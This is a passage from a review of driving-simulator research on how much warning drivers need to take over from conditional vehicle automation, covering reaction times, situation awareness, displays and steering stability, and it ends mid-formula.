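Reaction times can also be misleading. In the BMW simulator, Gold and colleagues gave half of their 32 drivers five seconds' warning and the other half seven. They excluded four drivers who had noticed the crash scene early and analysed the other 28. A separate group drove the same road manually with no warning tone, and the vehicle ahead pulled out either five or seven seconds before the crash scene.

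| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given five seconds' warning took over less well than those given seven, although they began to brake about a second earlier. They relied on the brake more, looked in the mirrors less and made fewer shoulder checks. Three of them stopped completely when they had no need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

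Gold and colleagues interpret the braking as a way to gain time. A driver who has just looked up from a tablet sees the wreck at once but doesn't know whether the next lane is free, and braking delays the decision to change lanes. It also endangers any vehicle close behind, which the driver usually hasn't checked for. Drivers braked less often when they had seven seconds, and less often still when they had been driving manually and already knew the traffic.

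The manual drivers also show that a fast reaction isn't bad in itself. Leaving out one driver who moved before the wreck came into view, those with five seconds responded after 1.23 seconds on average, sooner than either automated group, and their manoeuvres were much gentler. Reaction time alone doesn't show that they were quick because they understood the situation, while the automated five-second drivers were quick because they had to be.

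Drivers' awareness seems to have mattered more than the seconds they had left for the manoeuvre. Manual drivers given five seconds had about 3.8 seconds left when they first acted. Drivers using automation, who had looked away, were given seven seconds, and those who braked had 3.9 left. The automated group's peak acceleration was still about twice as high.

The comparison between five and seven seconds is less certain than its influence suggests, because the difference in peak acceleration was not significant (p = 0.42). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from 4.0 m/s² lower with seven seconds to 1.7 m/s² higher. The evidence that drivers given seven seconds still don't drive normally is much stronger. Even with only 13 manual drivers, the difference from manual driving was large and significant at both time budgets.

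### How seven seconds became the default

Liang and colleagues describe seven seconds as a commonly used budget for distracted drivers, citing the BMW experiment and later ones by Körber and colleagues (2016), Jarosch and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2024). The early experiments did not show that seven seconds in particular is enough. Damböck and colleagues found that drivers given four or six seconds did worse than in manual driving, and Gold and colleagues found the same with five and seven. Seven seconds was the longer of the two budgets Gold and colleagues tested, and many later experiments copied theirs.

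If every laboratory gives drivers a time budget of seven seconds, one can vary the traffic and another the driver's task, and their results remain roughly comparable. Seven seconds is also short enough to reveal differences between drivers that a minute's warning might hide. These research advantages don't justify designing cars to give seven seconds' warning. Körber and colleagues tested only seven seconds and, according to the review, suggested a budget of more than seven.

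Later work has raised two objections, the first of which concerns speed. Liang and colleagues report that Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. A fixed time budget already gives a faster car more distance, so this result suggests that the right number of seconds also changes with speed.

The other objection is that seven seconds suits little besides emergencies. Liang and colleagues' review cites Eriksson and Stanton's criticism that the seven-second convention may not meet most drivers' needs in real takeovers. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median delay is 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer when drivers are under no time pressure. A driver who would brake after three seconds in an emergency might then take five to six and a half seconds, leaving very little of a seven-second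 budget for the rest of the manoeuvre. A routine motorway exit shouldn't require drivers to hurry as they can in an emergency.

### Ten seconds to a minute

Wan and Wu (2018), in *The Effects of Lead Time of Take-Over Request and Nondriving Tasks*, tested time budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, an unusually wide range. According to Du and colleagues, the activities in this experiment and a related one by Zeeb and colleagues included typing, reading, watching a video, playing a game and napping. The activity had little effect on reaction time, but takeovers were worse after a video or a nap.

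Liang and colleagues report that longer time budgets at first made drivers steadier and reduced accidents, but very long ones brought no significant further gain in safety. Wan and Wu considered efficiency as well as safety, and judged ten seconds acceptable. Their ten seconds is the time from the takeover request to the hazard, so it isn't comparable with the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157.

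Liang and colleagues estimated from the published graphs that takeover times in this experiment stayed between about two and three seconds across all six budgets. Drivers therefore seem to have acted promptly even when they had a minute to respond. Other experiments in the review had similar results. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and recorded mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Drivers with the longest budget had twelve more seconds than those with the shortest, but made their first input about one second later. Shahini and colleagues (2023) found that drivers took 2.05 seconds with a five-second budget and 2.60 seconds with a ten-second one.

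The BMW drivers were unusual among drivers facing short budgets because they used about 0.4 seconds of every extra second before acting. In most of the other comparisons, nearly all the extra time went into the takeover buffer. This is encouraging for designers who want to lengthen an emergency warning, because drivers are unlikely to use much of the extra time before acting.

Drivers behave differently when they can choose when to take over. In *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2022) tested 12 lead times, from 6 to 60 seconds, for taking over to leave a motorway. The 30 people in the analysis took part from home. They played a number puzzle on their phones, heard a message (for example, that an exit was a mile ahead), watched a video of the road and pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over. The car was already in the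 exit lane and traffic was light.

| Time budget | Mean time until takeover | Standard deviation | Drivers who took over before the exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 s | 4.5 s | 1.4 s | 90% |
| 16 s | 11.0 s | 4.4 s | 83% |
| 30 s | 17.0 s | 9.6 s | 93% |
| 60 s | 26.8 s | 23.3 s | 90% |

Each additional second of time budget delayed the takeover by 0.4 seconds on average, and the delay was still growing at 60 seconds. The standard deviation at 60 seconds was large because some drivers took over soon after the message and others waited until they had almost reached the exit.

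Pressing a space bar is a poor substitute for taking the steering wheel, and nobody could crash. Telling people to take over when ready also encourages them to delay. Tan and Zhang list four earlier experiments with motorway exits and time budgets of 15 to 30 seconds in which drivers took only two to five seconds on average. In another, by Wörle and colleagues (2020), the car repeated its request in stages, starting 60 seconds ahead, and takeover times ranged from 3.3 to 50.4 seconds. A long budget doesn't always make drivers wait, but it makes their timing hard to predict when nothing on the road looks urgent.

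Tan and Zhang recommend 16 to 30 seconds for a planned exit, because drivers' answers to questions about the traffic stopped improving somewhere in that range. They narrow this to 25 to 30 seconds when they also consider how ready drivers felt, how high drivers' workload was and how much drivers trusted the system. At motorway speed, no sensor-based warning of a hidden crash could come that early, so the recommendation applies only to limits that the car can find on a map.

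### Can a warning come too early?

Some people argue that long warnings do harm, either because drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it, or because they understand the request but go back to their phones until it is nearly too late.

Liang and colleagues take the false-alarm argument from Huang and Pitts (2022), who warn that drivers may dismiss an early request, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. This is plausible because a driver who looks up and sees an ordinary road has no obvious reason to act. But according to the review, Huang and Pitts compared only four-second and seven-second warnings, neither of which was long enough to test this danger. Drivers took over after 1.75 and 1.79 seconds respectively, and Huang and Pitts recommended the seven-second warning.

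In the Stanford simulator, some of the drivers given eight seconds of warning said afterwards that they had not understood why the car was handing over, because they could not yet see the roadworks. The eight-second group liked the car slightly less than the five-second group did, rating it 4.4 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant. The study does not show whether confused drivers would have ignored the request, because the automation had already switched off and they had to drive.

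Tan and Zhang's participants found the longest warning too early, rating it 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant extremely early and 5 meant well timed. They do not seem to have regarded it as a false alarm, because their trust rose from 4.0 out of 9 with six seconds' warning to 6.4 with sixty, and their acceptance of the system rose from 4.5 to 6.5. The wording of the message probably helped. It named the exit and gave its distance, while Mok and colleagues' drivers heard only that the automation was off. This suggests that an early request confuses people mainly when it comes without a reason, and that a spoken explanation is a simple remedy.

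Neither experiment covers a car that often gives false warnings. Every request that Tan and Zhang issued preceded a real exit. A traffic jam two kilometres ahead will sometimes clear before the car reaches it, and a driver who has been warned of such jams may learn to wait before responding. Earlier warnings rely on longer forecasts, so this risk grows with the time budget even if drivers understand every message.

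There is somewhat better evidence that attention drifts back to the other task. With 45 or 60 seconds of warning, Tan and Zhang's participants still missed the exit in 6 of 57 trials. Those who missed it had ample time to press a key, so most of them had presumably carried on with the game or waited too long. But participants also missed exits with shorter warnings. The share missed varied from 3% with ten seconds to 33% with eight, and warning time had no significant effect. Extra time failed to prevent these misses, but the results don't show that it caused them.

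In the same experiment, the longer warning may also have left drivers less aware of the traffic. Participants answered 75% of the questions about the traffic correctly with a 30-second warning and 67% with a 60-second one. The drop disappears after a statistical adjustment that compares people who took over at the same distance from the exit. But with a 60-second warning, many took over much earlier, before they had looked at the road for long. The unadjusted figures are more relevant to designers because they reflect when drivers actually take over. Still, each percentage comes from only about 25 people, and the drop is small enough to be chance.

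Participants also misjudged their distance from the exit, by 42 metres on average with a six-second warning and 306 metres with a 60-second warning. The larger error mostly reflects the longer distance involved. As a share of the distance at which the request came, the error fell from about 31% to 19%.

The evidence suggests that drivers who receive an early request may not be watching the road when they need to act, though it doesn't show that long warnings cause crashes. An early notice followed by a later, firmer request would address this inattention while keeping the extra time.

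### The inverted-U proposal

In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues combine these ideas into a curve shaped like an upside-down U. As the time budget grows, takeovers improve, peak, and then slowly get worse. Liang and colleagues based the curve on a qualitative synthesis of 100 articles and did not fit it to data. Its axes have no numbers, so a designer can't use it to find the best time budget. The table lists the experiments that bear most directly on the curve's shape.

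| Experiment | Budgets | Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mok and colleagues | 2, 5, 8 s | Lane closure in a curve, driver watching the road | 3 of 9 failed at 2 s, none at 5 or 8 s |
| Damböck and colleagues | 4, 6, 8 s | Lost markings, ending lane, splitting road | Lane-change errors fell at each step |
| Du and colleagues | 4, 7 s | Eight urban and rural events | Same reaction time, gentler and safer at 7 s |
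| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 s | Crash blocking a motorway lane | Slower reactions and less braking at 7 s, still rougher than manual driving |
| Wan and Wu | 3 to 60 s | Several non-driving tasks | Safety levelled off, 10 s acceptable |
| Tan and Zhang | 6 to 60 s | Planned motorway exit | Awareness levelled off at 16 to 30 s, takeovers came later |

There is good evidence that takeovers improve as drivers get more time. Liang and colleagues cite Gold and colleagues for the overreactions that come with too little time, and Wan and Wu and Yin and Pan (2020) for the improvement with more time. Damböck's error counts fit the same pattern. For the claim that performance then levels off, the review relies on Wan and Wu and on Huang and Pitts, but only Wan and Wu tested time budgets long enough to show a plateau.

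The evidence that a warning can be too long is much weaker than the evidence that it can be too short. In their review, Liang and colleagues argue that too much time makes a takeover inefficient and spoils the driver's experience, citing the BMW experiment and the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. But the BMW drivers never had more than seven seconds, and they did better with seven than with five. The meta-analysis pooled takeover times, which show that drivers wait longer when they can, but not that they dislike having the extra time. The review also cites contrary evidence from Yin and Pan, who found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

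Some of the decline also follows from how one defines a good outcome. Liang and colleagues include efficiency and the driver's feelings along with safety, and they expect safety to stay high beyond the peak. If every second of waiting counts against the outcome, the curve must eventually fall even if nobody has an accident. Someone who cares only about collisions could accept the same data and draw a curve that rises and then levels off. The position of the peak depends on how many seconds of a driver's time one would trade for a given reduction in risk, and simulator experiments can't determine that.

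Liang and colleagues recognise that their curve needs testing, and propose simulator experiments with time budgets from far too short to far too long, scored on a combination of safety and comfort. They also suggest that designers should look for a range of acceptable budgets instead of a single best one, which seems sensible because the top of the curve appears quite flat.

### Why recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds

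The time budgets recommended in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, and Liang and colleagues give three reasons for the spread. One is that the experiments gave drivers different tasks. Damböck's drivers needed less than four seconds to keep a car in a curve, but some failed to read a sign and change lanes even with eight. An experimenter who tested only the curve would have recommended a much shorter budget than one who tested only the sign and lane change.

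Researchers also use different criteria for success. Yin and Pan asked elderly drivers what they preferred, whereas Wan and Wu looked for a time budget that was safe but not needlessly long. The criterion can change the result even within one experiment. When Damböck and colleagues stopped counting late lane changes as errors, the required time fell from eight seconds to six.

Finally, no fixed time budget suits every approach to a hazard, because the time available depends on the car's speed and its distance from the hazard. Liang and colleagues conclude that the budget should adapt to the situation and the driver.

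Their list of experiments suggests another explanation, which they do not mention. Nine of the experiments compared two or more budgets, and in six of those the researchers recommended the longest budget they tested. It was 7 seconds for Gold and colleagues and for Huang and Pitts, 7.5 for Clark and Feng (2017), 8 for Dogan and colleagues (2021) and 15 for Wu and colleagues. Such a recommendation depends on how long a budget the researchers tested. The longest one beat the shorter ones, but an even longer one might have done better.

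## How long it takes to understand the surrounding traffic

Most of the experiments behind these recommendations measured when drivers used the steering wheel and pedals, but drivers can use both before they know what is around the car. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues tested a takeover in which doing so was dangerous. Twenty-five people played Angry Birds on a mounted tablet while a simulated car travelled at 110 km/h towards a vehicle moving at 58 km/h. The seat vibrated to request a takeover 12 seconds before the car would have hit the slower vehicle. At that moment, a group of cars travelling at 150 km/h was about 50 metres behind in the left lane. The first would draw level in 4.5 seconds, so the safe response was to brake and let the group pass. The median driver had a hand on the wheel after 2.2 seconds, but in 23% of these takeovers, drivers pulled out in front of the group and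 forced it to brake.

Some of those drivers may not have looked behind them. Others may have seen the cars but misjudged how fast they were approaching. Drivers need more time to judge a car's speed than to notice the car.

### Three levels of awareness and how to measure them

Situation awareness is the usual term for what a driver knows about the traffic. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), one of the most cited definitions comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels:

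- **Seeing:** the driver has noticed a car in the left-hand mirror.
- **Understanding:** the driver realises that this car is in the lane they want to enter and is going faster than they are.
- **Anticipating:** the driver expects it to be alongside in four or five seconds, before they could finish changing lanes.

Researchers can't observe any of this directly, and each of their methods captures only part of it.

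| Method | What researchers record | What it mainly tests | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene reconstruction | Where people place the other cars after the screen goes blank | Seeing, and some anticipation if they also judge speeds | Depends on memory |
| Gaze and mirror checks | Where drivers look, and when | Seeing | Looking at a car is not the same as understanding what it is doing |
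| Hazard anticipation | Whether drivers look at a place where a hidden danger could emerge | Understanding and anticipating | Covers only the hazards that the experimenter chose |
| Questionnaires | How aware drivers think they were | All three levels, indirectly | People can't report what they failed to notice |

### Rebuilding a scene from memory

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed each of 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway. The clips showed the view from a car driving at 101 km/h in the middle lane, including its mirrors, with four or six other cars nearby. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The viewers then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or at the same speed.

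| What viewers judged | Clip length after which accuracy no longer improved significantly |
| --- | --- |
| Sideways position, which mostly reflects the lane | 3 s |
| Number of cars | 7 s |
| Position of the cars | 12 s |
| Relative speed | Still improving at 20 s, the longest clip |

People judge speed last because they have to find a car before they can work out its speed from changes in the scene. Eye movements fit this explanation. In the first few seconds, viewers divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked mostly at the road ahead and switched to the mirrors less often.

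Seven seconds is probably too short even for counting the cars. Lu and colleagues compared every pair of clip lengths, 15 comparisons in all, and therefore accepted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.0033. For the number of cars, the published effect size for 7 against 20 seconds is 0.54 with 32 people, which gives

t = 0.54 × √32 = 3.05

and a p-value of about 0.005. That narrowly fails the strict test but would easily pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Beyond nine seconds the effect sizes are close to zero, so nine seconds is a better estimate of where counting levels off. A later paper, by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, gives about seven seconds as the time that visually distracted drivers need to regain situation awareness. The 2017 clips support that figure only for the simplest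 judgements, and their viewers had no other task to distract them.

The other cars in the clips were never more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the viewer's own. A car 50 metres ahead that is 4.5 km/h slower will still be 41 metres ahead after seven seconds, so there is little change to see. In the simulator of Eriksson and colleagues, the cars approaching from behind were 40 km/h faster and would have closed a 50-metre gap in 4.5 seconds. Drivers should notice a difference of that size much sooner. The clips therefore don't show that drivers need 20 seconds to recognise a dangerously fast car, and they don't show how long people need to judge small speed differences well.

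### Watching a clip is easier than driving, mostly

The viewers had several advantages over a real driver. They did not have to steer, knew that a test was coming and could see the road and all the mirrors on one monitor without turning their heads. They saw the correct answer after every clip. They were 20 to 31 years old and came from an engineering university, where people tend to have good spatial skills. For reasons like these, Lu and colleagues warn that the times they measured may be too short.

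The viewing times also leave out the second or so that a driver needs to look up. Viewers were already looking at the screen when each clip began, so 12 seconds of viewing would correspond to about 13 seconds after a takeover request.

Other differences put the viewers at a disadvantage. They had to remember the scene while they moved sliders to place the cars, and they may have forgotten some of it. Lu and colleagues replaced the sound of the surrounding cars with a standard motorway noise, so viewers could not hear a car approaching. The test also covered every car, including cars behind that a driver could often safely ignore.

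It isn't clear whether steering helps or hinders people in understanding the surrounding traffic. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gugerty (1997) in which people remembered hazardous cars better when they were driving than when they were passengers. In another, by Mackenzie and Harris (2015), people spotted hazards more slowly while driving than while watching a video. A designer therefore can't use a fixed correction to convert times measured with video clips into driving times.

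Whether viewers felt they had had enough time was not significantly related to how well they rebuilt the scene. In an earlier pilot, seven people pressed a key when they would have felt safe to take over, and 12 seconds was generally long enough for them. The pilot measured confidence, which these results suggest is a poor guide to what a driver knows about the traffic. This is a concern for any plan to let drivers decide when they are ready.

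### When drivers check the mirrors

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured awareness by how long drivers took to first look at a mirror and at the speedometer. Their 60 participants, aged 20 to 76, used a fixed simulator. One group drove manually. For the other three, the car drove itself at 120 km/h while one group watched the road, one read newspaper articles on a tablet and one played Tetris on it. After the takeover request, the automation stayed on until the driver switched it off, and it stopped the car if the driver had not done so within ten seconds.

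In the Tetris group, 90% of drivers had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, 90% had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds, and 90% had switched the automation off after 7 to 8 seconds. It took 12 to 15 seconds before 90% had looked at a mirror and at the speedometer. The Department for Transport describes a 2018 paper by Vogelpohl and colleagues that appears to be a fuller account of this experiment, with the same kinds of task and the same two glances. That paper also concludes that drivers can switch automation off well before they understand the surrounding traffic.

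Subtracting 8 seconds from 12 or 15 doesn't give the delay for any one driver, because the slowest tenth of drivers at one step may not be the slowest at the next. The manual drivers, who heard a warning at the same point on the road, are a better comparison. Their glances came at most five seconds earlier than those of the distracted drivers, so even they took roughly seven seconds or more to reach the 90% mark. They presumably had less need to hurry, because they already knew what was behind them. The first mirror check is therefore an imperfect measure of when drivers become aware of the traffic, and automation and the game can account for at most five of the 12 to 15 seconds.

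Kuehn and colleagues also found that drivers in the automated groups braked for a critical event as promptly as the manual drivers and did not follow other vehicles more closely. Late mirror checks may do little harm when a driver only has to slow down, but they matter much more when the driver has to change lanes.

Newer eye-tracking research suggests that many drivers hardly check the mirrors. The Department for Transport experiment put 97 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University, most of them wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each did eight motorway takeovers, after activities such as watching a film, playing Tetris, reading a magazine or pretending to eat popcorn with cotton balls. In some takeovers, the car was approaching roadworks at 68 mph (109 km/h) and the driver had to slow down. In others, a traffic jam was clearing and the driver had to speed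 up from 37 mph (60 km/h).

After the request, participants looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely at the mirrors. Some kept using the phone after they started driving. The Department suggests that people may not have known where to find the information they needed. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that both situations required drivers to change speed but not lanes, so the speedometer was the obvious place to look. Nobody drove manually throughout, so the experiment can't show how often they would have checked their mirrors in ordinary driving.

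In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) also used gaze to measure awareness. They gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over in simulated town and country driving. In a second study, with 29 people, they compared warnings on the windscreen with warnings on the centre console. They recommend more time and windscreen warnings for harmless events in complex surroundings, and less time and console warnings for hazards in simple surroundings.

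The first half of that advice fits the evidence from the clips. The second half is harder to accept because shorter warnings led to more errors or rougher driving in the experiments by Damböck and colleagues and by Du and colleagues. Gomaa and colleagues based their advice on a combination of gaze, reaction times, workload, driving and brain activity, so a short time budget could score well overall even if drivers didn't understand the traffic well.

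### Noticing a danger that is still hidden

Hazard anticipation is a more demanding test than a mirror check, because the driver has to look where no hazard is visible yet. For example, when a truck is stopped beside a pedestrian crossing, drivers who understand the scene look at the edge of the truck in case somebody steps out.

Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, used a simulator to test how long drivers need to understand the traffic around them. Drivers did a task inside the car for more than a minute, with instructions not to look at the road, and then took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Another group drove manually throughout and detected nearly 40% more hazards than the group given four seconds. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to do as well as the manual group. The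 study tested no times between six and eight seconds, so the true threshold for these drivers could lie anywhere in that range.

These drivers were only 18 to 22 years old, as Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness*, and experienced drivers are generally better at anticipating hazards. The same researchers repeated the test with middle-aged drivers in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (2016). The middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall and reached the level of manual driving sooner, so eight seconds may be longer than an experienced driver needs. But car companies can't sell only to experienced drivers, so the result for novices is safer to use.

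### Why understanding takes longer than taking over

Drivers can brake as soon as they see a wreck, but to change lanes safely they also need to know what is beside and behind the car. They have to check these areas in separate glances, and to judge another car's speed they have to watch it for a while or look at it twice.

In the BMW simulator, drivers had an average of less than three seconds to look at the traffic before they first steered deliberately. After that long, the viewers in Lu and colleagues' study could roughly tell which lanes the cars were in but still miscounted them. Even at the end of the seven-second budget, a driver would have had only 6.1 seconds to look.

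Some of the gap between published takeover times and awareness times comes from comparing averages with 90th percentiles. Takeover times of two or three seconds are averages, while Kuehn and colleagues report that it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of highly distracted drivers to have looked. In the same group, 90% had switched the automation off within 7 to 8 seconds, which is a fairer comparison. The difference is still large, but it falls from a factor of about five to about two.

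The time drivers need to understand the surrounding traffic overlaps with the time they need to take over, so designers shouldn't add the two. Once drivers have taken over, they also have to keep the car steady in its lane, which takes attention they need for understanding the traffic.

### Displays that point out other road users

If drivers spend most of this time searching, the car might shorten the search by showing them where to look. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) report a promising result from 21 drivers with an average age of 20.6. The drivers took back control six seconds before reaching a hidden or emerging hazard at about 35 mph (56 km/h). A voice told them to take control while a picture showed the hazard ahead. Drivers who had been playing solitaire or reading on a tablet looked at 95.7% of the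 hazards, compared with 91.7% for drivers with no task.

That result is much better than Samuel's six seconds would suggest, and the picture is a plausible reason. Knodler and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold without it. But they tested no group without the picture and none that drove manually throughout, so the experiment can't show how much the picture helped. It also shows only that drivers look at a hazard the car has just identified, and they might still have missed a second one.

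Eriksson and colleagues compared displays whose images appeared to lie on the road ahead. In half of the takeovers, the fast cars were close behind and the driver had to brake. In the other half, they were about 165 metres back, which left room to change lanes ahead of them.

| Display, in addition to the vibrating seat | Pulled out in front of the fast cars | Braked although the lane was free | Median time to change lanes when it was free |
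| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% | 12% | 7.0 s |
| Sphere around the slow vehicle ahead | 21% | 33% | 6.7 s |
| Left lane marked as free or blocked | 15% | 3% | 5.5 s |
| Arrow showing whether to change lanes or brake | 16% | 7% | 5.5 s |

None of the displays made drivers put their hands on the wheel noticeably sooner. Drivers did make better decisions afterwards, but only when the display showed whether the lane was free or which action to take. Highlighting the slow vehicle with a sphere didn't help. Drivers could already see the vehicle, and some may have braked because they took the sphere as a danger signal.

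The sphere's poorer results may be partly due to the order of the maneuvers. With the other three displays, lane changes and braking alternated strictly, so a driver could guess which came next. With the sphere, the order was less regular, which could have made drivers more hesitant.

The gain in safety is also modest. Each percentage comes from about 75 takeovers, so marking the lane as blocked prevented about six dangerous lane changes. Drivers still made about eleven with a red barrier in front of them. All the drivers whose ages are known were 36 or younger. Neither experiment shows whether such displays help older drivers, who might benefit more from them or find them harder to interpret.

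Another risk is that drivers follow the display instead of checking for themselves. In the takeovers that required braking, drivers who saw the arrow at one point turned their heads less than drivers with no display. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the arrow may have reduced the need to check the left lane, or that drivers were looking at the arrow. Their displays were always right, so looking less did no harm. They did not test what drivers do when the arrow wrongly indicates a lane change.

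Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, propose a more ambitious system that would act like a friendly co-driver, picking out the road users that matter, predicting their movements and suggesting what to do. This is a research plan that has not yet been tested with users. Choosing which road users to show is a problem, because if the display marked every car, the driver would still have to search for the ones that matter. The system would also rely on the car's own sensors, and Sester and colleagues list bad weather that impairs those sensors among the reasons for a takeover. A car that hands over control because of heavy rain may therefore be unable to tell the driver whether the next lane is free.

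## How long it takes to steer and hold the lane steadily

Drivers who have taken over and know what is around them may still steer less smoothly than usual. Estimates of how long this lasts range from about 5 to about 40 seconds, partly because researchers measure different things and stop measuring at different times.

### Measures of steady driving

The most common measure is the standard deviation of lane position. A computer records the car's distance *y* from the lane centre *n* times and calculates

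standard deviation = √( sum of (y − average y)² ÷ (n − 1) )

This figure measures how much the car weaves, not whether it is in the right place. A car that runs perfectly straight along the edge of its lane scores zero. Even a perfect lane change raises the figure sharply, so it works best when the driver only has to stay in lane. The other measures describe what the driver does with the steering wheel.

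| Measure | How researchers calculate it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of steering angle | The same formula, with the angle of the steering wheel as *y* | Bends and lane changes raise it |
| Steering reversals | Times per minute that the driver turns the wheel back by at least 1 degree | Good lane keeping also needs small corrections |
| High-frequency steering | Steering activity at 0.3 to 0.6 cycles per second, divided by all other steering activity | A rise can mean poor control or closer attention |
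| Chained corrections | Steering peaks above 5 degrees that another such peak follows | A quick lane change needs two opposite peaks anyway |

### Where the 40 seconds comes from

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports the longest of the often-quoted times. Merat and colleagues analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds, on a motorway with gentle curves and a speed limit of 70 mph (113 km/h). The automation switched itself off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road centre for ten seconds. They then examined the first minute of manual driving in five-second steps.

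For the first ten seconds, the car wove very little and drivers made few steering corrections. Both rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds and levelled off after about 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers needed 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it.

Drivers probably held the wheel loosely during the ten-second lag and began to correct actively afterwards. They must have been steering to some extent, because at 70 mph a car pointing 1 degree off course moves sideways by half a metre every second and would soon have left its lane on a curving road. The warning may have contributed to the delay, since the only signal the paper describes is a small panel below the speedometer that lit up while the automation was on. A driver who hears a tone would probably start correcting sooner.

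Merat and colleagues also did not compare these drivers with people who had been driving manually all along, so the 35 to 40 seconds is how long steering took to stop changing, which may not be how long it took to become normal.

Drivers did somewhat better after the predictable handovers. Their gaze stayed fairly steady on the road, whereas drivers who had lost the automation by looking away took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road centre, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. They also drove more slowly, averaging 113 km/h compared with 118 km/h.

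The evidence on lane keeping is weaker. The standard deviation of lane position averaged 0.27 metres after predictable handovers and 0.51 after the others, but the difference was not significant. After the other handovers, it varied so much between drivers (with a standard deviation of 1.24) that a few people must account for most of the average. High-frequency steering was significantly higher after the predictable handovers. Merat and colleagues interpret the extra corrections as a sign of better control, although many researchers would interpret them as a sign of worse control.

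The two drives also presumably differed in how many drivers were watching the road at the handover. When looking away triggered it, every driver's eyes were off the road, but some drivers in the six-minute condition were probably already looking ahead. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of expecting the handover from the benefit of looking ahead when it comes.

### Steadier after a game of Tetris?

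In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues studied the same first minute in a simulator at the University of Nottingham. Their 16 participants sat in a car that followed a traffic jam at 40 mph (64 km/h). The car asked them to take over either 5 or 50 seconds before the automation ended, and they could not take over sooner. The jam cleared just before the handover, so they could accelerate. Each person drove four times, twice after playing Tetris on a tablet and twice without playing.

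Drivers kept their lane less steadily in the first ten seconds when they had not been playing Tetris. Without the game, their lane position varied most in the first five seconds and significantly less in the next five, whichever request they had received. After the five-second request, their lane keeping improved again later, so they took up to 25 seconds to settle. When drivers had been playing Tetris, Pampel and colleagues found no significant change from one five-second step to the next.

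One suggested explanation is that the game kept drivers more alert. The other is that drivers with nothing to do tried to switch off the automation by turning the wheel, as they could in many real cars, so the wheel was already turned when they got control. In that case, the experiment itself would have caused the wobble.

The result is also tentative, because it rests on changes over time within each condition, and lane keeping averaged over the whole minute did not differ significantly between conditions. With only 16 drivers, it is no reason to think that playing a game improves steering, though it does suggest that idle drivers don't necessarily steer steadily.

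Longer notice had a clearer benefit for speed. After 50 seconds' notice, drivers sped up sooner on the empty road, so they averaged 103 km/h over the first minute, compared with 98 km/h after 5 seconds' notice.

### Shorter estimates

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* combined 704 takeovers by 58 drivers on simulated city streets. The standard deviation of the steering angle settled about 8 seconds after the driver took over, and speed settled after 8 to 10 seconds.

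These times can't contradict the 35 to 40 seconds from Leeds, because the last interval analyzed began only 12 seconds after the takeover. A measure counted as settled once no later interval differed significantly, so the analysis would have missed changes after the last interval. Drivers also had to change lanes at a junction and park, so the route required some of the steering. Skin conductance, a sign of stress, took longer to settle than the driving measures and was still changing when the measurements ended.

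The same article cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control. The average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Drivers presumably wait until the car has been steady for a while before saying "stable", which would make these times longer than those from steering data.

Drivers may need less time on real roads. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a public-road experiment in which no hazard followed the handovers and every driver was steady within five seconds.

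### Steering tuned to the wrong speed

One reason drivers steer unsteadily after a takeover is that they turn the wheel by an amount that was right when they last drove. *Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on how people keep their movements matched to what they see. Drivers learn how far to turn the wheel for a given error in position, which engineers call the gain, and feedback from each movement keeps it up to date. They get no such feedback while the car steers itself.

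Speed matters a great deal here. If one ignores tyre slip, then

sideways acceleration ≈ speed² × angle of the front wheels ÷ wheelbase

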